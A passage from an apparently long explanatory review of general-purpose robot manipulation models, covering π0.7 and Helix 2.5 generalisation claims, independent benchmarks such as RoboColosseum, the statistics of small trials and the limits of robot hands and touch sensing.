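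The prompt can also include pictures. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so a second model, which Ai and colleagues built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws what the robot's cameras should see when the step is complete. π0.7 then generates movements to reach these subgoal images. This differs from a WAM, which generates the picture and the movements together in one model. The image generator has learned from web pictures and video of people, so it can draw scenes that are missing from the robot data. Generating the images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so π0.7 can work without the pictures when speed matters more.

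### The air fryer test

The best-known test of π0.7 on a new task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. Given only the overall command, the robot completed part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish, according to the company's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026).

A person then coached the robot one step at a time, telling it to grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer. The robot did much better with this coaching. The company's earlier models did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they could not follow the instructions well enough.

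Coaching makes the test easier because the person decides the order of the steps and which hand to use, and notices when each step is complete. The robot only has to make short movements, such as pulling a handle or putting an object into a container, and its training data contain many movements like these.

Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a planner that generates the instructions. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice, the robot did roughly as well with this planner as with a live coach, though nobody had teleoperated it through any of them. The planner learned from sessions on the same tasks, so this is adaptation rather than generalisation, but a household would find it much easier to talk a robot through a chore than to teleoperate it.

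Physical Intelligence later searched the training data for anything that could have taught the model about air fryers. It found two episodes in which a robot in a home pushed an air fryer's basket shut or moved it, along with recordings from DROID, an open-source dataset made with a Franka arm. The company says these look quite different from what its robot did in the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this because the arm in the DROID clip opens an air fryer drawer and places a bottle inside, which is very similar in structure to loading a potato. Ai and colleagues also say that similar appliances appeared in their video of people and in outside datasets.

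The Decoder's objection weakens the claim that the task was new, but the robot still did more than copy. The DROID clip shows a different arm in a different setting, and its joint movements would not have worked on Physical Intelligence's robot.

### Shirt folding on a robot with no folding data

Most of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from a small, light two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The company had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. When given subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80 percent of trials.

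The robot's movements differed from the recorded ones. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, whereas π0.7 made the UR5e arms grip from straight above, which suits their position. To put shirts in a bag, the small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open, but π0.7 used a single UR5e arm, which is tall enough to drop the shirts in from above.

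For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots. All had used the small robot extensively, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair, and each made three attempts without practising first. They earned 90.9 percent of the available points, while π0.7 earned 85.6 percent. The operators' success rate was 80.6 percent, almost the same as the robot's. The paper reports 30 human trials in total, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 percent. With so few trials, the standard error of the human success rate is about 7 percentage points, so the true human and robot rates could differ noticeably.

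The test gave π0.7 and the human operators the same hardware, so it compares only how well they controlled it. On a first attempt, π0.7 did about as well as an expert operator, though the operators would probably have improved with a few hours of practice. They were also working through heavy arms with imprecise grippers, so the result doesn't mean that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person does by hand. An ordinary adult using their own hands would fold a flat T-shirt nearly every time.

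π0.7's training data already included the UR5e pair putting a pouch in a backpack and stacking plastic containers. Only the combination of these arms with folding was new. A robot missing from the training data altogether would be a harder test.

Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 percent on tasks in the training data. The rates are 60 to 80 percent for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that had no training data for those tasks.

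### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure tested its humanoid robot in new places more systematically with Helix 2.5, the model it announced for the robot in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set for the trials in advance. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. It had to fold a towel within three minutes, with the four corners meeting to within an inch. To make the bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third and leave the fabric smooth. A trial failed if the chore was only partly finished or if a person stepped in for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each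 chore and did not adjust it between homes.

Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. An otherwise identical policy without pretraining completed 9 percent according to Figure and 8.3 percent according to Леви. Either gap is far too large to be due to chance.

A success rate of 56 percent on whole chores requires a much higher rate on each step. If the robot tidied a living room with 14 toys 56 percent of the time, and its attempts were independent, it would have to handle each toy successfully about 96 percent of the time. It can also correct some of its mistakes. 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one of Figure's videos, the robot missed the last object on the floor and tried again from another angle. In another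 video, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which a person could do in about one minute.

Figure calls the result zero-shot, but only the homes and the objects were new. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that the company had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere. Figure reports that no test chore made up more than 1.90 percent of Index, its collection of human video. Infobae takes this to mean that none was overrepresented, but 1.9 percent of a million hours is 19,000 hours, so the model may have trained on a great deal of bed-making. Figure also says that Index has 116 different environments in every 1,000 hours, so a home that the robot has never entered may still resemble many in the data.

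Figure trained Helix 2.5 on Index from random starting values, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model. The policy that scored 9 percent also started from random values, but learned only from the recordings of the chores. The experiment therefore shows that human video is much better than no pretraining, a substantial result for data that contain no robot movements. It doesn't test whether human video is better than the web images and text that π0.5 started from. That would take another policy, trained on the same chores but starting from a vision-language model.

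Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that was trained and tested in the same place. In new homes, Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate with half as much task data. All these results come from the company and, according to Gulf News, have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

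### Recombination or interpolation

Researchers disagree about whether these models interpolate or recombine when they succeed at something new. A model interpolates when it blends what it learned from similar cases. It recombines when it joins skills from separate recordings into a combination that none of them contains, which is called compositional generalisation. For example, a model trained on a bottle going into an air fryer can load a potato by interpolation. If its data showed only drawers opening in some recordings and potatoes going into bowls in others, it would have to recombine those skills to load the potato into the air fryer.

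How well a model recombines what it has learned affects how much data it needs. For example, with 1,000 tasks and 50 robot bodies, a model that only interpolates needs recordings close to each of the 50,000 combinations. A model that recombined perfectly could learn from about 1,050 sets of recordings, one for each task on any body and one for each body to learn how it moves. Real models must fall between these extremes, but a developer whose model was near the lower one could cover far more household work with the same amount of data.

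Ai and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new in such a large dataset, and that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical consequences are similar either way, since a user could just ask for a new task. That is true for someone who only needs the robot to use one air fryer, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how the robot will do with other appliances. If the robot succeeded because of the DROID clip, it may fail with an appliance that has no such clip, and neither the owner nor the developer would know in advance which appliance that will be.

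Some of π0.7's results are hard to explain by interpolation alone. In the training data, a robot clearing a table always puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to do the reverse, so that copying the most similar recordings would produce the wrong action every time. Earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge when the recordings showed only the reverse, but it needed the subgoal images to do so. These tests show that π0.7 can recombine objects and destinations, but they don't require the arm to make an unfamiliar kind of movement.

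The shirt-folding result is stronger evidence than the air-fryer result because a company knows which robot made each of its recordings. Checking that the UR5e arms never folded laundry is therefore much easier than checking that nothing in the data resembles loading an air fryer. Helix 2.5's results do little to settle the dispute, because the model could cope with 30 new homes by interpolating among the thousands of recorded ones.

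Ai and colleagues also retrained π0.7 without the 20 percent of robot data that had the most varied tasks. On short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, this model did substantially worse than one trained without a random 20 percent. This would be expected whether the model recombines skills or relies on close matches in its training data, because varied data contain more of both.

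A more selective version of this experiment could separate them. For the air fryer, a developer would retrain the model on several edited copies of the dataset and test each one without a coach:

| Recordings removed | Result if the model interpolates | Result if it recombines |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of equal size | little change | little change |
| Anything going into an air fryer or similar drawer | sharp fall | little change |
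| The same, plus all other pulling of handles | sharp fall | sharp fall |

The middle row is the decisive test because the model would still have recordings of drawers opening and of objects going into containers. The last row checks that the task depends on the handle-pulling skill. The developer would have to choose the test tasks before looking at the data, preferably at random. They would also have to find close matches by comparing images and movements, because similar actions can appear under different labels. Success would probably decline gradually as the closest matches were removed, and the steepness of the decline would indicate how far the model can generalise beyond its data.

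This would be expensive but feasible, since Ai and colleagues trained eight models just for the laundry comparison. Helix 2.5 would be a cleaner subject than π0.7 because Figure trained it from scratch on its own recordings, whereas π0.7 starts from a Google vision-language model whose web data Physical Intelligence cannot edit.

### Learning a new task from one demonstration

When a model can't do a new task by either route, it needs some data from the task itself. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) examines how little is enough. It reports that pretrained policies fail on many new tasks without a demonstration, sometimes because they don't follow the instruction at all. Fine-tuning on one demonstration gets the robot to attempt the right task, but in some cases it succeeds less than 5 percent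 of the time.

The MiDAS method then lets the robot practise. It leaves the large model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that edits each action chunk before the robot carries it out. The robot loses a point for every step until it completes the task, so it scores highest by finishing reliably and quickly. Because early attempts nearly always fail, the training software replays the few successes disproportionately often. The method produced large gains on simulated tasks, and about six hours of practice improved the performance of a physical robot with two arms.

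Kowshik and colleagues also found that the robot's tolerance of changes in appearance and wording came mostly from pretraining, and that practice made the new skill more reliable when objects were in slightly different positions. Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice extended the skill further without more demonstrations. Situations that called for a different way of handling the object remained difficult after practice.

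## What independent trials show

Nearly all the success rates given so far come from the organisations that built the policies. A developer chooses the tasks, the room, the number of attempts and what counts as success, and each of these choices can greatly change the result. Since 2025 several groups have run larger trials under stricter rules, some of them on models that other organisations built. RoboColosseum, the largest, ran until late October 2026 and found much lower success rates on new tasks than the companies report.

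### Why robot ability is hard to measure

Robot trials are harder to repeat than language model tests because the results also depend on the arm, the cameras, the lighting, the objects and the person who resets the table between attempts. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not yet been peer-reviewed, reports that most groups use their own hardware, objects and success criteria. Many run only 10 to 20 trials per task, and only 16.7 percent of the papers give a confidence interval or a similar measure of uncertainty. Company videos are even weaker evidence because they may show only the best of many attempts.

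Small differences in the set-up add to the problem. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. These three factors gave hundreds of combinations for each task, and the team ran 2,331 physical trials across three tasks. A paper that reports fifteen trials has sampled very little of this range, and if its few arrangements happen to suit the policy, its reported success rate will be too high. The team's software chooses each new arrangement to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible, and typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 than choosing at random.

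### What 25 trials can establish

Suppose a robot folds 20 shirts correctly out of 25. The measured success rate is 80 percent, but a robot whose true rate is 65 or 90 percent could also get this score. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

interval = [ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For the shirts, the interval runs from 61 to 91 percent. It narrows slowly as the number of trials grows:

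| Result | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49 to 94 percent |
| 20 of 25 | 61 to 91 percent |
| 40 of 50 | 67 to 89 percent |
| 160 of 200 | 74 to 85 percent |

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. If one folds 20 shirts out of 25 and another folds 15, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could explain it. A researcher would need about 900 trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 80 and 85 percent.

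The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions that matter. Two hundred attempts with one shirt on one table give a narrow interval, but it applies only to that shirt on that table, not to a damp jumper.

### Simulated benchmarks

Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, and researchers rely on it heavily. Three sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN, account for over 70 percent of the surveyed papers that include simulated tests. The best models have almost no room left to improve on LIBERO. Several score above 98 percent and differ by about two points, a gap that changing the random seed could produce.

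A high LIBERO score also requires less ability than it seems to. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, cites a policy that scored 95.1 percent with 0.54 million parameters, whereas VLAs have billions. Hickok also cites a study in which researchers replaced the written instructions with task numbers and nearly matched the best published results. A policy can therefore do well by recognising which familiar task it faces, without understanding the instruction. When other researchers made modest changes to the scenes, policies that had scored above 90 percent fell below 30 percent or to zero.

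Some simulators copy a particular physical robot closely, but their results may not continue to match real performance. SimplerEnv predicted real performance well on the robots its designers used. A later study of five policies, with 1,115 physical trials, found only weak agreement between SimplerEnv's ranking of the policies and their real-world ranking.

Hickok built a detailed simulation of his table and SO-101, an arm with about $120 to $150 of parts. He then ran five policies on the same 45 layouts in the simulation and on the physical arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both tests, but every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 49 percent of simulated trials and 18 percent of physical ones. The results differed partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of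 place more easily.

The robot company X Square Robot, in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), claims a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and physical scores after careful calibration. Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, so it would be the same if every simulated score were 20 points too high. A well-calibrated simulator can therefore help developers choose between policies, but households can't yet rely on it to predict how often a robot will succeed.

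### RoboArena and blind comparisons

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own test scenes instead of running identical tests in every laboratory. They wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were running. They then scored each policy's progress and recorded which one they preferred.

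Software then combined the preferences into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. The basic formula is

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_*A* − θ_*B*))

where θ is a policy's strength. Two equally strong policies each win half the time, and a lead of 2 in strength gives an 88 percent chance of winning. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of the task, because a task on which both policies fail reveals little about which is better.

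The team made 612 comparisons among seven policies on one type of robot, a Franka arm. To check the method, they also ran all seven policies on all the tasks, 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from blind pairs was closer to this exhaustive ranking than the ranking from the usual fixed set of tasks was. The blinding is important because several members of the team also helped develop π0.5, and an evaluator can't favour a policy without knowing which one it is.

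### RoboColosseum's results without adaptation

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this approach much further. They hired up to 30 full-time operators, rather than relying on students and volunteers, to work for 41 days in offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They tested five VLAs (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2) and three general language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). They used four robots: the SO-101, a Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

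In the Open Track, operators invented tasks using the objects around them, and two unnamed models attempted each task. The VLAs had trained on general recordings from the same type of robot, but no model had demonstrations of its task. The operators made 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites and rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, including picking up and placing objects, opening and closing things, handling cloth, and using tools. No model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category. The best VLA overall, MolmoAct2, had success rates of 6 to 13 percent across the categories.

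Across all the models, the average success rate fell from 30.7 percent on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4 percent on those rated 9 or 10. The first figure can exceed the 13 percent ceiling because every category mixes easy and hard tasks. Average progress fell from 56.6 to 3.5 percent over the same range, so the robots usually failed near the beginning of the hardest tasks.

To rank the models, the team used the same kind of formula as RoboArena, with the difficulty of the task in place of the opposing policy:

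P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability θ equals the difficulty β succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 below β succeeds 12 percent of the time. The operators' ratings give a first estimate of β, which is then lowered if both models succeed and raised if both fail.

The success rates depend on which tasks the operators chose. Operators had to pick tasks they considered feasible, and more cautious operators would have recorded higher rates. The low rates show that current open models rarely finish a task that a stranger makes up on the spot, but they are not an estimate of how much housework a robot can do, because the tasks were not drawn at random from the work people do at home.

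Nvidia obtained similar figures by a different method. In *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), one vision-language model invented tasks using the objects in front of a Franka arm and another graded the video, so the trials needed hardly any human help. Each of five policies made 350 attempts. The success rate was 13.1 percent for DreamZero, 7.7 percent for π0.5 and 3.4 percent for GR00T N1.7. Nvidia built three of the five policies, including the most successful one, so the ranking is not independent evidence, but the company had little reason to understate its own models' performance. On a smaller set of tasks that people prepared and graded, DreamZero's success rate rose to 31.6 percent.

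### General language models against robot models

The three language models had no special training for these robots. They received camera images, joint angles and the instruction, and replied with target joint positions for one movement at a time, at most 30 times per trial. In 901 comparisons between a language model and a VLA, the language model made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. Compared with their VLA opponents, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 12.1 percentage points more progress and GPT-6 Astra 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 averaged 7.5 points less.

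The language models were surprisingly competitive with the VLAs, which had trained on thousands of recordings of robots at work. But both kinds of model performed poorly, and none scored above 13 percent.

Hickok's experiments suggest that the language model GPT-6.1 Sol is better at working out where an object should go, while the VLA G0.5 is better at picking it up. He gave the language model 60 simulated tasks with the small SO-101 arm. When it commanded each movement directly, it completed 35 percent of them and succeeded in only one of twelve attempts to put a single object in a bin. When it wrote programs that used standard routines to locate objects and calculate joint angles, it completed 67 percent. When it also handed the grasping to G0.5, it completed 85 percent, compared with 53 percent for G0.5 alone.

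The language models also take much longer. On the physical arm, the combined system took a median of 197 seconds per trial, compared with 38 seconds for G0.5. Hickok's time limit excluded pauses while the model was computing, and RoboColosseum allowed up to 120 seconds for each decision.

### What 100 demonstrations changed

In the second part of RoboColosseum, the Fine-tune Track, each VLA trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times. Each robot had its own five tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent.

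| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Franka | 84.0 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| Two YAM arms | 93.6 | 20.0 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 30.4 |
| G1 humanoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the YAM arms, π0.5 swept up tissues with a dustpan, took a bowl out of a microwave and cleared a table without a failure in 75 trials. Its lowest success rate with those arms was 72 percent, at stacking paper cups. These results are the best independent evidence so far that a general robot model can become dependable at a short task after a modest amount of training.

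The gap between 13 and 93.6 percent doesn't measure the effect of the demonstrations, because the Open Track used different tasks and its VLAs started from differently trained versions of the models. The operators also recorded the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot and surroundings, so the result doesn't show how π0.5 would do with the same microwave in another kitchen.

Each model's performance also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into a pen holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer far enough but got the marker into the holder in 88 percent of trials. When closing a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only seven. For safety reasons, the operators stopped LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial of a drawer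 task with the YAM arms, and GR00T N1.7 after nine trials with the microwave. The missing trials count as failures, which lowers both models' averages.

The humanoid had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. No policy completed any of these tasks. With no successes in 125 trials, a policy's average success rate on these tasks is probably below 2.4 percent. The best policy met 23.2 percent of the progress criteria, and in four of the five tasks the first criterion was only to walk forward.

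The humanoid was physically capable of the tasks, because people had steered it through each one 100 times to record the demonstrations, but the policies failed to learn the tasks from those recordings. The humanoid's tasks were also longer than the others and combined walking, squatting and turning with the use of the hands, so the study cannot separate the effect of the robot's body from the effect of the harder tasks.

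### Rankings that change with the robot

If one model were simply the best, it would lead on every robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they don't agree at all:

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of robots and *n* is the number of policies. Each policy's total is the sum of its four ranks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between those totals and their average. Ranked by progress, π0.5 came second, first, first and fourth, for a total of 8. The other totals are 11, 11, 14 and 16, and the average is 12. *S* is therefore 38, and *W* is 456 / 1,920, or 0.24. Random rankings would agree at least this well about four times in ten.

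Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which the policies differed only in how soon they failed. Excluding the humanoid raises *W* to 0.51, a moderate value. Each robot had different tasks, so even this figure mixes the effect of the robot with the effect of the tasks.

A model's success before fine-tuning was also a poor guide to its success afterward. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track but first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. A company choosing a model to train for its own warehouse would therefore learn little from a ranking made before fine-tuning, though this comparison covers only five policies.

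The Open Track rankings are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the models separately in each. For the Franka and YAM arms, about 85 percent of model pairs were ranked in the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, the figure was 59 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. Rankings also differ between studies. In Nvidia's trials with a Franka arm, π0.5 ranked above both GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, whereas it ranked below both in the Open Track.

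### How far the results apply

RoboColosseum could test only models that its organisers could obtain and run, which left out the newest closed ones. π0.5 is about a year older than π0.7, and both π0.7 and Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded more than half the time when their developers tested them on new tasks or in new homes. Those models may be better, or their developers may have chosen tasks that suited them. Probably both are true, but nobody can say how much each explains the results until outsiders choose the tasks and run the tests.

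The study is also not fully independent. Some of its authors, including the corresponding author, helped develop MolmoAct2, and the SO-101 and YAM models in the Open Track trained on datasets from that project. Blinding prevents an operator from favouring MolmoAct2, but a model may still have an advantage from training on data that its own developers collected. MolmoAct2's lead over the other VLAs therefore deserves some caution. The conflict of interest does not help explain the low success rates, because MolmoAct2's were low too.

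### Toyota's test of pretraining

RoboColosseum compares pretrained models with one another, so it cannot show whether pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) tested this on the institute's own models, which it calls large behaviour models, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then fine-tuned them on single tasks. For comparison, it trained a separate policy from scratch on each task with the same demonstrations.

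The team ran 1,800 physical trials in random order, and the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot. Each policy had 50 trials per task under each set of conditions, and 200 in simulation. The team chose tasks hard enough to keep success rates near 50 percent, because a task that every policy passes or every policy fails doesn't show which policy is better. The team therefore gives more weight to the differences between policies than to the success rates.

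Averaged over all the tasks, the pretrained and fine-tuned policies did better than those trained from scratch. On 16 simulated tasks that had appeared in the pretraining data, they were significantly better on three under familiar conditions and on ten when the team changed the conditions. Lin and colleagues similarly found that adding data helped robots cope with change but not with tasks they already knew. Pretrained policies also learned new tasks from fewer demonstrations.

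Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policies were no better than the single-task ones on any of the physical tests, and significantly worse on three of eight. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have contributed to these results.

The large number of trials also revealed a failure that ten attempts might have misrepresented. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, a fine-tuned policy succeeded only 33.5 percent of the time, far less often than the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of the 200 trials, the robot never moved from its starting position. The freezing stopped when the team changed the conditions, even though the changes made most tasks harder.

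## Hands, contact and touch

In the RoboColosseum trials, MolmoAct2 usually left the lid slightly open when it tried to close a laptop. A lid two millimetres open looks almost the same as a closed one in a camera image, but a person pushing the lid feels it stop. Most of the policies in the earlier sections have no touch sensors, and roboticists disagree about whether robots can match human hands without them.

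### Dexterity, precision and strength

Dexterity is the ability to use the fingers to move many kinds of object into the position a task requires, and to adjust the grip as the contact changes. It differs from precision, which is how closely a machine reaches a specified position, and from strength, which is how much force it can apply. A welding arm can return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre, and a bench vice squeezes harder than any hand, but neither can turn a key around in its grip. A person's hands are far less precise than the welding arm, but a person can turn the key by feeling where it is and correcting the grip as it moves.

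Researchers have no agreed way to measure dexterity. *Handle with care*, an article by Smith for the cloud company Nebius, quotes Rich Walker, director of the British hand maker Shadow Robot, as saying that no one can define dexterity very well. Walker adds that designers have no engineering science of touch they can use to work out what sensing a hand needs for a given object. In most studies, researchers therefore choose a list of tasks and count successes.

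### Why contact is hard

Suppose two fingers hold a glass from opposite sides. Friction at the two contacts has to support the glass's weight, so the smallest force with which each finger must press is

grip force = weight / (2 × μ)

The coefficient of friction, μ, is the largest sideways force a contact can resist before it slides, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. A 0.2 kg glass weighs about 2 newtons. To hold it between two fingers, each finger must press with about 2 newtons if the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, or about 5 newtons if it is wet and μ is 0.2. A wet glass can look identical to a dry one, and even visible droplets don't reveal μ. Always pressing with 5 newtons would hold the glass in either case, but the same force might crush a paper cup.

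A robot has little time to correct a wrong guess. If its fingers press the wet glass with only 2 newtons each, friction supports about 0.8 newtons of the glass's weight. The glass then accelerates downward at about 6 metres per second squared and slides 10 centimetres in less than 0.2 seconds. As noted earlier, π0 can take about 0.65 seconds to begin responding to such a slip.

Contact also makes forces change abruptly. Moving a finger one millimetre through the air adds no contact force, but once the finger touches the glass, the same movement might add one newton through a soft rubber pad or tens of newtons through a metal fingertip. Most policies output positions rather than forces, so they set the grip indirectly by commanding the fingers to a point slightly beneath the glass's surface. The joint motors push harder the further the fingers are from that target. A policy can learn suitable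 targets from demonstrations, but they work only if the new glass is about as stiff and slippery as those in the demonstrations.

*DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive contact is to small differences. People steered simulated robot hands through 30 short tasks. The researchers then restored each starting position and replayed the same commands in the same simulator. Replays succeeded 98 percent of the time for opening and closing things, but only 65 percent for insertion and assembly and 38 percent for scooping up tomato. Tiny differences in the calculated contacts grew until the task failed. A physical hand adds play in its joints and variations in friction, so a policy has to keep correcting its movements.

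Cameras are least useful during a grasp. Zaki Hussein, the founder of the touch-sensor company Touchlab, told Smith that the hand blocks the camera's view at exactly that moment. Hussein sells an alternative to cameras, but he is right about the geometry. Cameras on the wrists help as the hand approaches an object, but they can't see the surface under a fingertip.

### Human and robot hands

Current robot hands can move in nearly as many ways as the human hand, but their sensing does not come close. The robot figures in the table come from manufacturers or from articles about their products.

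| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Drive | Touch sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | more than 20, some of them linked | muscles pulling tendons | about 17,000 receptors |
| Tesollo DG-5F-S | 20 | motors acting directly on the joints | optional |
| Robotera XHAND 1 | 12 | motors acting directly on the joints | force and direction, around each fingertip |
| Tacta Hand | 15 | fluid-driven tendons | pressure and temperature |
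| Robotiq 2F-85 gripper | 1 | one motor and a linkage | 28 points on each fingertip |

Strength is not the main shortfall of robot hands. According to Geeky Gadgets' *Tesollo DG-5F-S Humanoid Robotic Hands*, the Tesollo hand weighs 880 grams and handles loads of up to 12 kilograms. That is enough for nearly anything in a kitchen. An adult can squeeze with roughly 300 to 450 newtons, but few chores require that much.

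In a robot hand with a tendon drive, motors in the forearm or palm pull cables that bend the fingers, much as muscles do. Keeping the motors out of the fingers lets the fingers be slim and light and the motors large. But cables can only pull, so each joint needs a spring or a second cable to straighten it. The cables also stretch and wear, and friction along their path makes it harder to infer from the motors what the fingertips are touching. Shadow Robot's best-known hand uses a tendon drive. In 2019, OpenAI used one of these hands to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube after, according to Smith, about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

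A linkage drive uses rigid bars instead of cables. Bars hardly stretch and can transmit large forces, but they take up space and usually make several joints bend together in a fixed pattern. A linked finger can close around a bottle but be unable to bend only its last joint. Motors mounted at the joints avoid both problems, but they make the fingers heavier and have to fit in a small space, which limits their power. They can also yield when something pushes back, which Geeky Gadgets' *ROBOTERA Brings Human-Like Touch to Humanoid Robotics at CES 2026* presents as a safety advantage of the XHAND 1. Soft hands have flexible fingers that bend around an object without exact control. In *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands*, Ma (2025) describes some with air-filled textile bellows rated for millions of cycles, and concludes that no single drive combines the best force, speed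 and ease of control.

Sensing is further behind. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* cites research that found 17,000 touch receptors in the human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of these receptors respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Robotiq (2026) sells gripper fingertips that check for slips 1,000 times a second, fast enough for the gripper to tighten on a wet glass before it has visibly moved. Tacta Systems (2026) claims that its sensor covers the human range of pressure, from 250 to 700,000 pascals. Over one square centimetre of fingertip, that is 0.025 to 70 newtons, well beyond the 2 and 5 newtons in the glass example. But pressure alone doesn't show whether a grip is tight enough. A finger pressing with 2 newtons gives the same pressure reading on a wet glass as on a dry one, and the difference shows only when a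 sensor detects the wet glass slipping.

Durability is the hardest quality to judge from a specification. Brooks writes that no one has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Robotiq, which sells the simpler alternative, also calls custom-built tactile hands fragile. Tacta Systems says its hand lasts for millions of cycles and plans to deploy it in customers' factories in early 2027. A hand that closes every ten seconds for 16 hours a day completes a million cycles in about six months, so "millions" could mean one year of use or several.

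### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, published his essay in September 2025. He argues that the humanoids now in development will not become dexterous, whatever their developers spend on training them. His argument has five premises:

1. Learning from raw data succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the data into a suitable form.
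2. Nobody has done this for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Video of people working doesn't contain touch.
5. Robots learn immediate reactions, whereas people follow plans that touch adjusts.

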